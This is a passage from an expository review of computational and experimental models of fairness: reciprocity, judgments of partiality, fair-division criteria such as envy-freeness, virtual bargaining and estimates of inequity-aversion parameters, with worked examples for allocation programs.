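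Take a total of 1, an offer of 0.2, and a proposer who expects her to accept with probability p. He expects 0.2p for her and 0.8p for himself, which puts her 0.6p behind. If she accepts rather than refuses, she gains 0.2 and he gains 0.8, so her utility changes by

0.2 − ρϑ × 0.6p × 0.8

In equilibrium his expectation is correct. If she sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses, both must be equally good for her, so this change must be zero. That gives p = 0.417/(ρϑ), capped at 1.

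With a ρ of 0.74, the model matches the experiment for two of the alternatives. The responder refuses 44% of the time when the alternative was 5/5, where ϑ is 1, and 9% of the time when it was 10/0, where ϑ is ε, set at 0.62. The model fits less well when the alternative was 2/8, which the responder refused 27% of the time. The simple version sets ϑ to 1 because a more generous offer was available, and so predicts 44%. A fuller version allows for a proposer who could be more generous only by becoming the poorer of the two. This allowance applies fully to 2/8, so ϑ is ε and the prediction is 9%. Falk and Fischbacher treat the drop from 44% to 27% as confirming their theory. The drop is in the right direction, but neither version predicts its size.

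Evidence independent of this formula supports including both intentions and outcomes. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) found that intentions matter both when people punish and when they reward. Models that used only payoffs or only intentions did not fit their data.

### What these models demand of an agent

To use Falk and Fischbacher's model, an agent must know every offer the other player could have made and both players' values of ρ and ε. At each move, it must also estimate what the other player expects of it and find an equilibrium in which those estimates are correct. In an open system, it would have to guess most of this.

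The result can depend on how the model treats these beliefs. In the example for Rabin's model, a proposer who expected a refusal seemed more unkind. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, the same proposer seems neutral because he expects both players to get nothing.

A program that only answers offers could avoid most of the difficulty if it assumes that proposers expect acceptance and multiplies alpha by the intention factor. With an alpha of 0.6, an offer of 8/2 when 5/5 was available has a utility of 2 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.6, and the program refuses. If the proposer had nothing better to offer, the intention factor is ε. With ε at 0.5, the utility is 2 − 0.3 × 6 = 0.2, and the program accepts. This fits into de Jong and Tuyls's template without beliefs about beliefs, although the program still has to know what else the proposer could have offered.

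A different simplification is to judge the person instead of the act. In a model that David Levine published in 1998, each agent has a level of altruism a, between −1 and 1. The weight that agent i puts on agent j's payoff is

(a<sub>i</sub> + λa<sub>j</sub>)/(1 + λ)

where λ, from 0 to 1, measures how much the other's character matters. With a λ of 0.5, a mildly altruistic agent with an a of 0.2 puts a weight of 0.33 on the payoff of someone with an a of 0.6. For a spiteful person with an a of −0.8, the weight is −0.13, so the agent would pay a little to harm that person. Agents don't usually know each other's altruism, so they have to infer it from behaviour.

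### Inferring favouritism

Observers judge the motives of a person who divides money between two others, even when she has no stake in the result. They may suspect partiality, which means favouring one recipient for reasons unrelated to the recipients' claims. *Constructing Social Preferences From Anticipated Judgments* (Kleiman-Weiner, Shaw and Tenenbaum, 2017) models this suspicion and its effect on the person who decides. Unlike the template, this model can represent a bystander's judgement.

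They begin with a base decision maker, who cares about the recipients' rewards and about proportion to merit. If r<sub>i</sub> is the reward of recipient i and m<sub>i</sub> is that recipient's merit, the inequity of a decision d is

I(d) = Σ |m<sub>j</sub>r<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>r<sub>j</sub>|

summed over all pairs of recipients. It is zero when rewards are proportional to merit, as in Adams's equity theory. The utility of the decision is

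U<sub>base</sub>(d) = Σ a<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub> − w × I(d)

where a<sub>i</sub> is the weight on recipient i's reward and w is the weight on inequity. If the decision involves chance, the model uses expected values. People do not always choose the best option, so the probability of each decision is proportional to exp(k × U<sub>base</sub>(d)). A higher k makes the best option more likely.

The second part of the model is a judge, who sees the decision and works backwards to the weights by Bayes' rule:

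P(partial, a | d) ∝ P(d | a) × P(a | partial) × P(partial)

Before seeing anything, the judge assumes a 50% chance that a person is partial. An impartial person puts a weight of 1 on everyone's reward. A partial person puts a weight of 6 on the favourite's reward and −6 on the other's, and the two recipients are equally likely to be the favourite. The 6 and the value of 0.003 for k are both fitted.

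Suppose Alex and Josh have equal merit, and their colleague can give 1,000 dollars to one and 100 to the other, or 100 to each. The full judge averages over possible values of w, but the arithmetic is simple if w is 1. For an impartial person, either unequal decision has a utility of 1,100 − 900 = 200, and so does giving 100 to each, so all three are equally likely. Someone partial to Alex gets 6,000 − 600 − 900 = 4,500 from giving him the large bonus, 0 from equal bonuses and −6,300 from favouring Josh. Such a person will almost certainly give Alex the 1,000 dollars. If Alex gets the large bonus, the judge therefore calculates

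P(partial) = (0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0)/(0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.6

If both get 100, the probability of partiality falls almost to zero, because a partial person would hardly ever choose that.

The third part is a decision maker who anticipates this judge:

U(d) = U<sub>base</sub>(d) − v × P(partial | d)

With the fitted v of 1,350, giving Alex the large bonus has a utility of 200 − 810 = −610, while equal bonuses still have a utility of 200. The probability of choosing equal bonuses rises from 33% to about 85%, even though the decision maker's dislike of inequity has not increased.

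### The bonus experiments

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model with paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first experiment, 89 participants said how they would divide bonuses between two employees with the same job and salary. They could give $1,000 to one and $100 to the other, or give both the same amount ($0, $100, $500, $1,000 or $1,100). Another 104 participants read how a coworker had divided the bonuses and said which employee they thought he liked better.

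When the employees had equal work evaluations, over 75% of participants gave both 100 dollars, although they could have given one of them 1,000 without reducing the other's bonus. Almost half gave both nothing when that was the only equal option. The other group of participants judged a coworker who gave unequal bonuses as highly partial, even when his only alternative was to give both employees nothing.

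When one employee had the better evaluation, most participants gave that employee the larger bonus. Over 70% did so even when they could have given both employees 1,000 dollars or more, withholding at least 900 dollars from the other employee to preserve a difference. Yet participants judging the coworker's decision rated equal bonuses as the least partial, even though one employee deserved more. A program that rewards merit may therefore look biased even to people who would have made the same decision.

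The model's inequity term explains the choice of unequal bonuses, but the calculation depends on the scale used for merit. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report only that the better employee's merit was four times the other's. If the merits are 4 and 1 and w is 1, the base utility is 500 for unequal bonuses and −1,000 for 1,000 dollars each. With merits of 0.8 and 0.2, the utilities are 980 and 1,400, so equal bonuses score higher. Anyone reusing the fitted parameters would need to know which merit scale was used to fit them.

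The second experiment returned to employees with equal evaluations and added the option of flipping a coin to decide who would get the 1,000 dollars. In total, 54 participants made choices and 158 judged the coworker's decision. The judges did not see a coworker who flipped the coin as partial. When the equal bonus was 100 dollars or less, the participants making choices now flipped the coin instead of wasting the money. The final division is just as unequal after a coin flip, so the procedure made it acceptable to them. In the model, a partial person would avoid the coin because it gives the favourite only a 50% chance, so flipping it is evidence of impartiality.

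This result may have a simpler explanation. Before the coin lands, each employee can expect 550 dollars, so a person who wants equal expected payoffs would also flip it, without thinking about observers. The base model can't represent that motive, because it measures the inequity of each final outcome and then averages them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also support the claim that appearances matter with earlier experiments, in which people were willing to create inequality at their own expense, but less willing to create inequality that might look like favouritism.

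Overall, the predictions fitted the average answers closely, with an R squared of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit). A version without the aversion to seeming partial reached 0.82. When the researchers fitted the parameters to random halves of the data and predicted the other halves, the full model reached 0.93 and the simpler one 0.74. The 0.93 also covers judgements of partiality, which the simpler version does not predict. For choices alone, the full model reached 0.96.

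These figures are impressive for a model with five fitted parameters, but the cases were very similar. All came from three situations, each with the same five amounts for the equal bonus, so the held-out half differed from the rest mainly in the sums involved. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by giving up 900 dollars of an imaginary company's money. Someone dividing real bonuses might find that choice harder to explain to the employee who could have had the money.

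### Looking impartial and being impartial

An agent that follows the full model avoids favouritism partly because someone might notice. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would be less reliably fair than a truly good person, because this motive disappears when nobody is watching or when observers can't interpret the action clearly. In the example with Alex and Josh, setting v to zero reduces the probability of equal bonuses from 85% back to 33%. Under the model, a decision maker who can make favouritism harder to detect, perhaps by delegating the decision, may also practise more of it.

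The designer of an allocation program doesn't need to rely on this motive, because she can give all recipients equal weights, which makes the program impartial whether or not anyone is watching. The judge is more useful for monitoring agents that other people have built, since it needs only their decisions and the options they had. If observers will also judge her own program, she can let it use a random draw, provided they can check the draw, because an agent that only reports a coin flip could still be favouring someone.

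Such a judge could also learn from a series of decisions. If an agent with the same three options gives Alex the large bonus twice in a row, the probability that the agent is partial rises from 60% to 82%, and a third time raises it to 93%. If Josh gets the large bonus the second time, the probability falls almost to zero. Taking turns can therefore serve the same purpose as a coin flip when the same agents meet repeatedly.

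Observers' judgements also depend on what they already know. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to suspect partiality more readily when the decision maker and a recipient are friends. If observers start with an 80% probability of partiality instead of 50%, a single large bonus for Alex raises it to 86%. A decision maker known to have a favourite therefore has more reason to waste money on equal bonuses, even if he is being impartial this time.

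### Judging people who may not know what others want

The same method can support reciprocity between agents that never play the same game twice. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* describes simulations that generate new options and payoffs for every interaction. A rule such as "cooperate if the other player cooperated last time" cannot be applied there, because no action is labelled "cooperate". The successful agents inferred what others valued from how much those others gave up to help, and favoured those who seemed to follow the same strategy. They did better than the standard fixed rules even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player social dilemma for which those rules were designed.

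These inferences are less reliable when the person deciding doesn't know what others want, since a bad result may come from ignorance. Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning about social preferences with uncertain beliefs*, built this uncertainty into a model of how people judge one another. They developed it further in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality* (2023). In the later model, person A takes some items from a shared supply and leaves the rest for B. The utility of A's decision is

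U(d) = w<sub>A</sub>R<sub>A</sub>(d) + w<sub>B</sub>E[R<sub>B</sub>(d)]

where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the values of what each person gets. The E stands for an expectation based on A's beliefs about B's tastes. An observer who knows A's tastes and beliefs can infer the weights by Bayes' rule.

Suppose there are two cupcakes and two doughnuts, and A, who prefers cupcakes, may take two items. A second item of the same kind is worth half as much as the first. If A knows nothing about B's tastes, each kind has the same expected value for B, say 10, so leaving one of each gives B an expected 20 and leaving two doughnuts gives 15. Taking both cupcakes therefore looks inconsiderate. But if A knows that B values a doughnut at 10 and a cupcake at 2, leaving two doughnuts gives B 15 and leaving one of each gives 12. Taking both cupcakes is then the best choice for both of them, so it doesn't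 suggest that A ignored B.

The model needs a second item to be worth less than the first. Davis and colleagues initially tried a version without this assumption, but it made every choice equally considerate when A knew nothing about B's tastes, which contradicted earlier findings about how people judge such choices. With the assumption added, the model closely matched participants' judgements in three experiments, while simpler models that ignored A's knowledge did not. The weights range only from 0 to 1, so these tests cover indifference and concern for others but not hostility.

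In a fourth experiment, participants knew how much A cared about B and had to infer what A knew. If a considerate person leaves two cupcakes, she probably thought the other person liked them. An observer can therefore use the same model to work out whether someone who made a poor division meant well but was misinformed.

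## Judging a whole allocation by welfare, shares, envy and agreement

Whatever a person's motives, an observer can also ask whether she chose well for the group. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, reduced this question to a hotel manager who has to serve the same drink to two guests and gains nothing from the choice. In one of their cases, the guests would enjoy the drinks this much:

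| | Guest A | Guest B | Total | Less satisfied guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Drink 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Drink 3 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| Drink 4 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 2 |

Maximising total utility selects drink 3. The maximin rule, which maximises the utility of the worst-off guest, selects drink 2. Minimising inequality selects drink 1, where the guests' utilities differ by only 1, and making one guest as happy as possible selects drink 4.

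Both guests prefer drink 2 to drink 1, so a rule that only minimises inequality can leave everyone worse off by choosing drink 1. The Fehr and Schmidt function avoids this here because, with an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3, both guests would still prefer drink 2.

### What people choose for others

Gates and colleagues showed participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 20 tables of this kind and asked which drink they would like to serve. They wanted to know what people think a decision maker should do. They did not ask which drink was fair, because people tend to connect that word with equality and helping the needy. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about fairness judgements.

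Most choices fit several rules at once, so Gates and colleagues worked backwards from all 20. They scored each drink under each rule and divided the score by the highest one in the table. Under the worst-off rule, for example, drink 2 scores 5/5 = 1 and drink 3 scores 4/5 = 0.8. If F<sub>q</sub>(k) is the score of drink k under rule q, and θ<sub>q</sub> is the weight a participant puts on that rule, the probability that she serves drink k is proportional to exp(Σ<sub>q</sub> θ<sub>q</sub>F<sub>q</sub>(k)), the same form that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used for choices between bonuses. No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to 1. Gates and colleagues found the weights that made each participant's choices most probable, then counted how many participants put the most weight on each rule. They tried five versions of the story, with 33 to 36 participants in each:

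| Who serves the drink, and to whom | Worst-off | Total | Inequality | Happiest guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human manager, to two guests | 83% | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| A robot, to two guests | 63% | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| A robot, to two friends | 83% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| A robot, to two strangers | 71% | 6% | 6% | 18% |
| A manager, to the participant and another guest | 48% | 18% | 6% | 27% |

The worst-off rule came first in every version. In the version with the human manager, weights estimated from half the participants and half the tables predicted 72.9% of the other participants' choices on the remaining tables, compared with 25% for guessing.

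The weights rank the rules but do not measure how strictly people follow them. Even with all of a participant's weight on the worst-off rule, the formula gives drink 2 a probability of only 33%, because the scores in the table are so close. In the first four versions, participants' choices also matched the total and inequality rules better than random choices would have.

In the last version, participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which one. The philosopher John Rawls proposed this thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, and argued that it would lead people to protect the worst-off. But the worst-off rule was less popular in this version. Some participants treated the choice as a gamble, with comments such as "one of us might as well be very happy". However, participants had no money at stake, and the overall difference between the five versions was not statistically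 significant.

In a second experiment, participants served the same two guests two or three times. Serving drink 2 twice gives the guests totals of 10 and 16. Serving drinks 3 and 4 once each gives them 16 and 13, which is better for the worse-off guest, although either drink alone leaves the worse-off guest with less than drink 2 does. When Gates and colleagues applied the rules to the totals over two drinks, the worst-off rule best described 87% of the 24 participants. When they applied the rules to each drink separately, it best described 58% for the first drink and 46% for the second. An agent that repeatedly decides for the same people should therefore probably keep a running total. The evidence is weaker for three drinks, where the fitted weights predicted only 10.9% of the combinations that other participants chose, compared with 5% by chance. But when they showed new participants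 the totals directly, the worst-off rule again best described more than 80% of them.

All of these choices involved two guests and moderate trade-offs. If one option gives each guest 5 and the other gives one guest 4 and the other guest 80, the worst-off rule selects 5 for each, and it seems unlikely that most people would agree.

People's choices also depend on what the numbers represent. Gates and colleagues compare their results with a 1984 study by Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel, who asked people to divide fruit between two recipients. When the recipients needed the fruit for its vitamins, 82% chose the division best for the worse-off recipient. When the recipients differed only in their tastes, 28% did so, and 35% chose the division with the largest total.

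In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) gave economics and law students a similar task with several goods to hand out. According to Gates and colleagues, respondents to one problem preferred withholding an item, which left two people with 49 and 48, to handing it out, which would have left them with 49 and 53. In another problem, they preferred giving three people 45 each to giving them 48, 60 and 52, which was better for all three. These choices appear to support the inequality rule strongly, though Gates and colleagues suggest other explanations. In the first problem, respondents may have wanted to give both people the same number of items. In the second, they had to add up the values of four items for three people and may not have noticed the better division.

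### Criteria based on each person's own values

The total and worst-off rules require utilities that are comparable between people. If guest A doubled all her ratings, her favourite, drink 4, would have the largest total. In their work on bargaining, Herreiner and Puppe contrast such rules with criteria like envy-freeness, which use only each person's own values. A person gains nothing under these criteria by doubling her ratings, because her values for everyone else's goods double too.

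Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, give an example in which four pirates divide ten goods. One of the pirates values all the goods together at 236 dollars. She receives a trophy worth 43 and a jacket worth 30, so her bundle is worth 73. An allocation meets one of the following criteria if the condition holds for every recipient:

| Criterion | Condition | What it means for this pirate |
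|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | She values no other bundle more than her own | Every other bundle is worth at most 73 to her |
| Proportionality | With n recipients, she gets at least 1/n of her value for all the goods | Her bundle is worth at least 236/4 = 59 |
| Maximin share | She gets at least what she could guarantee herself by dividing the goods into n piles and taking the worst one | Her bundle is worth at least 55 |
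| Envy-freeness up to one good | Any envy would disappear if she ignored one good in the envied bundle | Every other bundle is worth at most 73 without its best good |
| Proportionality up to one good | She gets a proportional share, or would with one more good | Her bundle is worth at least 59, if necessary after adding one good |

Her 73 is above 59, so she has a proportional share. She may still envy someone, depending on how the other three divide the remaining 163. If one of them has the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, which she values at 38, 32 and 31, his bundle is worth 101 to her. Without the diamond it would be worth 63, less than her own, so her envy is within the "up to one good" limit. An envy-free allocation is always proportional when a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its goods, because if none of the four bundles is worth more to her than her own, hers must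 be worth at least a quarter of the total.

Her maximin share is below the proportional share of 59 because she can't divide these goods into four equal piles. Her best division has piles worth 63, 60, 58 and 55, with the trophy and three low-value goods in the smallest, so her maximin share is 55. A bundle worth 57 would therefore meet her maximin share without being proportional.

Researchers use the weaker criteria because the stronger ones are sometimes impossible to meet. If two people both want a single valuable item, no allocation of it is envy-free or proportional. When the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, allocations that are envy-free or proportional up to one good always exist, and a computer can find them quickly, but an allocation that gives everyone their maximin share may not exist.

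The weaker criteria can be very easy to satisfy, however. When there is only one item for two people, giving it to either one satisfies all three criteria. The other person would feel no envy if the item were ignored, and she would have everything if she received it. If she split the goods into two piles herself, the worse pile would be empty.

### What recipients accept

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, put 150 people in the pirate's position, paid them a flat dollar, and had each judge ten bundles. One group of 30 saw only their own bundle and said whether it was acceptable. They accepted 85% of proportional bundles and 78% of bundles that were proportional only up to one good. The difference was not statistically significant, so Hosseini and colleagues suggest that proportionality up to one good may be the most useful threshold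 in practice.

This seems too optimistic. In the example above, a pirate who received only the treasure map, worth 20 of the 236 dollars, would meet this criterion, because adding the trophy would bring her to 63. The experiment would also class her bundle as "small", meaning that it falls short of the maximin share but could reach it with one more good. Participants accepted small bundles far less often than any other kind. The 78% therefore describes the bundles these participants happened to see, and an algorithm that guarantees only proportionality up to one good could produce much worse ones. The maximin share better separated the bundles this group accepted from those they refused.

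The other four groups saw everyone's bundles. Two answered the same question about acceptability, and the other two chose whether to keep their bundle or swap it for another pirate's. Hosseini and colleagues counted keeping the bundle as a sign that the participant found it fair.

| What participants knew about values | Found their share acceptable | Kept their bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own | 81% | 34% |
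| Also how the other pirates valued the bundles | 65% | 28% |

Averaged over both rows, 73% found their share acceptable but only 31% kept it. The offer to swap probably measures something other than fairness, since a person can consider her share fair and still take a better one. When participants knew only their own values and could swap for a bundle they valued more, they did so 85% of the time. When they could also see that the swap would leave the other pirate worse off, they still swapped 72% of the time.

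The way participants are asked also affects which criterion they seem to favour. When they could swap bundles, they kept envy-free ones significantly more often than any other kind, since nobody in an envy-free allocation has a better bundle to take. When they judged acceptability instead, Hosseini and colleagues found no significant difference between envy-free and proportional bundles. A designer using the swap data would conclude that people care a great deal about envy-freeness, but the acceptability judgements give little reason to prefer it to proportionality.

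Information about other people's values lowered acceptance from 81% to 65%, but the smaller drop in the swap groups was not significant. Hosseini and colleagues also conclude that people find their share fairer when they can see everyone's bundles. The evidence for this is weaker, because the group that saw only their own bundles also judged small bundles, which the other groups never received. For the three kinds of bundle that both groups judged, Han and colleagues report acceptance rates of 80% when people could not see the other bundles and 86% when they could, which is not a significant difference.

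The answers about acceptability also cover only what Hosseini calls "fair for me". One participant found their own share acceptable but added that "it doesn't necessarily mean that it was fair for the whole crew". People who had to agree on a division in bargaining experiments seem to have considered the whole allocation. Hosseini reports that they cared most about inequality, and that envy mattered only once a division was efficient and reasonably equal.

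Envy-freeness also appeals to people other than American and Canadian online workers. *Allocating an indivisible good* (Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues, 2007) reports majority support for it in a questionnaire study of students in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia. The students disagreed more about what else should count. The Belgians were the most inclined to divide resources equally, the Burkinese gave more weight to innate capacities, and the Indonesians focused on what each person had produced.

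### What the parties would have agreed to

People may judge an allocation by asking what those affected would have agreed to, rather than by applying a fixed criterion. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that much of moral judgement works this way. Contractualism is the view that morality rests on agreement. "Resource-rational" means that people approximate the ideal agreement as well as their limited time and mental effort allow.

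To predict the agreement, Levine and colleagues mostly use the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would have without a deal, so it applies the Nash product that de Jong and Tuyls criticised as a target for software agents. Suppose two people divide 10 tokens, each worth 1 dollar to the first person and 2 dollars to the second. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5. The rules discussed earlier give different results, assuming that the tokens are divisible:

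| Rule | First person gets | Second person gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Best for the worst-off, or least inequality | $6.67 | $6.67 | $13.33 |
| Nash bargaining solution | $5 | $10 | $15 |

The first person would never agree to the allocation with the largest total, because it leaves him with nothing. Levine and colleagues expect most people to think it fairer to give each person five tokens.

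The solution also depends on what each person would get if the talks failed. If the first person could get 3 dollars elsewhere, the product becomes (x − 3) × 2(10 − x), and his share rises to 6.5 tokens.

If the guests get nothing without an agreement, the products for the four drinks are 12, 40, 44 and 24. Bargaining would therefore lead to drink 3, whereas the worst-off rule selects drink 2. Gates and colleagues did not include this product among their rules, so their experiments can't show whether it would have described people's choices better.

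### Rules as shortcuts

Real negotiation takes time, and the other party may not be available. Levine and colleagues propose that people save effort in two ways. They can imagine the negotiation instead of holding it (virtual bargaining), or reuse the result of an earlier one. They can also agree on something more general than the case at hand, such as how much weight to give each person's welfare or which actions to forbid. A family that has agreed to split desserts equally doesn't need to renegotiate for every cake. On this account, moral rules are often stored agreements, which people reopen when a case is unusual or the stakes justify the effort.

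Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in *When rules are over-ruled* (2024), using situations too unusual to have a ready-made answer. In one, a stranger offers a man called Hank a large sum, such as 1 million dollars, to paint his neighbour's house blue, but Hank cannot reach the neighbour to ask permission.

Suppose the unwanted paint would do the neighbour harm equivalent to losing 10,000 dollars. A strict rule against altering other people's property forbids the deal. Maximising total welfare permits it even if Hank keeps all the money. If the standard is what the neighbour would have agreed to, the answer depends on how much Hank gives him. Participants' judgements followed this last pattern, and the virtual-bargaining model fitted them better than models based only on rules or only on welfare.

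A program that judged the case this way would first have to identify everyone affected and estimate what each would gain or lose under each possible deal. It would also need an estimate of what each would have without a deal, which corresponds to the non-participation value in de Jong and Tuyls's template. It could then search for the deal with the largest product of gains. If Hank pays the neighbour s dollars, the product is (1,000,000 − s) × (s − 10,000), which is largest when s is 505,000.

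But the neighbour would be better off with any payment above 10,000 dollars. The program therefore has to define "would have agreed" as either the result of even-handed bargaining or the least the neighbour would take, which differ by almost half a million dollars in this example. The responder's threshold in the Ultimatum Game raises the same problem, since people often refuse offers that would leave them better off.

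Finally, the program must decide when to imagine a bargain and when to follow the rule. Levine and colleagues' account suggests weighing the effort of bargaining against the expected improvement, but a published reply, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), argues that computing capacity alone does not determine which process people use. In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have begun to develop a probabilistic model of virtual bargaining.

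Some other evidence for the account is less decisive than the house-painting study. Levine and colleagues illustrate virtual bargaining with two players who earn nothing unless they choose the same option. Option A pays them 10 and 9, and option B pays them 1 and 11. The first player would never agree to B, so both choose A. But A also has the larger total and is better for the worse-off player, so the total and worst-off rules also predict A. Levine and colleagues also cite other games in which players did not simply choose the largest total, and experiments in which people who divided resources together came close to the Nash bargaining solution and considered the result fair.

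The account has most difficulty with unequal bargaining power. A worker with no better option may accept very low pay and poor conditions, which leaves both sides better off than they would be without the deal. The Nash bargaining solution predicts such an agreement, yet many people consider it unjust. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may be applying a rule that a whole society would accept if its members did not know who would be in the weaker position. A program that set wages or prices by simulating only the bargain between the two parties would give the worst terms to those with the fewest alternatives.

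## Setting the model's parameters from human data

Most of the worked examples so far use an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3. A program that bargains with real people needs values based on how people behave. Researchers have obtained very different values, depending on who took part and what they had to decide.

### From choices to alpha and beta

Alpha can be calculated from the smallest offer a responder accepts. In the inequity-aversion model she accepts any share of at least α/(1 + 2α). If s is the smallest share she accepts, solving for alpha gives

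α = s/(1 − 2s)

A responder who accepts 30 of 100 euros but refuses 29 has an alpha between 0.29/0.42 = 0.69 and 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The estimate is much less precise for someone whose lowest acceptable offer is close to half. A responder who accepts 45 but refuses 44 has an alpha between 3.67 and 4.5, and one who refuses 49 has an alpha above 24.5. A few such people can dominate an average, so researchers often set a maximum alpha.

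Estimates of alpha also depend on the design of the experiment. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that responders demanded more under the strategy method, in which they commit in advance to an answer for every possible offer. An alpha based on such answers may be too high for someone who faces a single real offer. Responders also demanded more when the players divided a loss, so an alpha estimated from gains may be too low for sharing out costs or chores.

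Accepted offers contain no information about beta, because the model predicts that everyone accepts half or more. A gift in the Dictator Game shows only whether beta is above or below 0.5. To measure it more finely, researchers vary the price of equality. Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt (2007), in *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?*, offered people a choice between 200 dollars for themselves with nothing for another person, and x dollars for each. The unequal option has a utility of 200 − 200β, so a person is indifferent when

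β = 1 − x/200

Someone who takes the 200 when the alternative is 120 each, but prefers 130 each, has a beta between 0.35 and 0.40.

A similar list of choices measured alpha without a proposer whom participants could blame. Participants chose between 40 dollars each and a split of 200 dollars that gave them the smaller share. Someone who accepts 73.60 dollars for herself and 126.40 for the other person over the equal option, but rejects 70.60 and 129.40, has an alpha of about 0.58.

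Both calculations assume that people don't care about the total. A person who wanted only the largest total would switch to the equal option in the beta list at about 100 dollars each, so her beta would appear to be about 0.5. In the alpha list she would never choose 40 each, so her alpha would appear negative. The procedure also fails for people who switch back and forth. Of 116 people involved in international climate policy, only 50 gave answers consistent with the model on both lists.

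### The distribution Fehr and Schmidt assumed

Fehr and Schmidt did not estimate a value for each person. In 1999 they assumed that the population consists of four types, and in three later papers on employment and ownership contracts they reduced these to two. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, list both versions. The last column here follows from the acceptance formula:

| Version | Share of people | Alpha | Beta | Smallest acceptable offer out of 100 |
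|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 30% | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| 1999 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 1999 | 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33.3 |
| 1999 | 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44.4 |
| Contract papers | 60% | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Contract papers | 40% | 2 | 0.6 | 40 |

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this work as a case study to argue that experimental economists should tighten their standards. They objected that the ultimatum data do not uniquely determine the 1999 distribution, and that Fehr and Schmidt changed the parameters when they had new data to explain.

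Fehr and Schmidt replied to the article before it appeared. They say they chose the 1999 distribution because it was consistent with the ultimatum data, and that they never claimed it was the only such distribution or that they had estimated it. They describe their test on other games as a deliberately crude first check. They used two types because solving the contract games with four was very tedious, and they used the same two in all three papers. They also report that their critics had withdrawn two earlier charges, one about the conclusions Fehr and Schmidt drew from one of their theoretical results and the other about the model's predictions for competitive markets.

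Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called Binmore and Shaked's critique deeply flawed. Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had disputed any of their factual claims. The two sides hardly disagree about the distribution, since Fehr and Schmidt accept that many other distributions would have fitted the ultimatum data.

For a program that makes offers, the choice of distribution matters a great deal. This table shows the average profit from dividing 100 euros if responders who are exactly indifferent accept:

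| Offer | Average profit, 1999 distribution | Average profit, contract papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7 | 59.4 |
| 26 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 34 | 59.4 | 39.6 |
| 40 | 54 | 60 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 |

The best offer is 34 euros with the 1999 distribution and 40 euros with the simplified one. But under the simplified distribution, offering 1 euro does almost as well, because 60% of responders accept any offer. Real responders refuse very low offers too often for that to work. A simplification that helps an economist solve a contract game can therefore be harmful in a bargaining program.

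The pairing of alphas with betas is another assumption. In the 1999 distribution, 40% of people have both an alpha of at least 1 and a beta of 0.6. These are the people who would contribute to a common pool and punish those who don't. If alpha and beta were independent but each kept the same overall frequencies, only 16% of people would have both.

### What later studies measured

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. The weighted average was 0.467 for alpha (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for beta (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution implies averages of 0.85 for alpha and 0.315 for beta, so it was close on beta but probably too high on alpha.

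The individual estimates contradict some of the model's assumptions. The median estimate of alpha was only 0.12, and about 40% of the estimates were zero or negative. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind more than being ahead, but beta was at least as large as alpha in 83 of the 140 cases with estimates of both. The correlation between the two parameters was 0.04, which supports treating them as independent. When Nunnari and Pozzi corrected for possible publication bias, both averages stayed clearly above zero, though average alpha fell to 0.34.

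Much of the variation comes from the task. The regression results imply these averages, to which the last column adds the acceptance threshold:

| Task | Alpha | Beta | Smallest acceptable offer out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between divisions alone | 0.24 | 0.37 | 16 |
| Playing a game in which others also act | 0.83 | 0.23 | 31 |

Nunnari and Pozzi think that alpha measured in games includes reciprocity as well as a dislike of being behind. This agrees with the earlier experiments on intentions. A program that bargains should use the value from games, 0.83, because it has to predict refusals whatever their cause. But if the program already has a separate term for intentions, using that value would count reciprocity twice.

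### Whether a person's parameters carry over to other games

A measured alpha or beta is most useful if it predicts what the same person will do in other situations. To test this in *Inequity Aversion and Individual Behavior in Public Good Games*, Dannenberg, Riechmann and colleagues (2007) measured people's parameters with modified ultimatum and dictator games, then paired people who had particular preferences in Public Goods Games with and without punishment.

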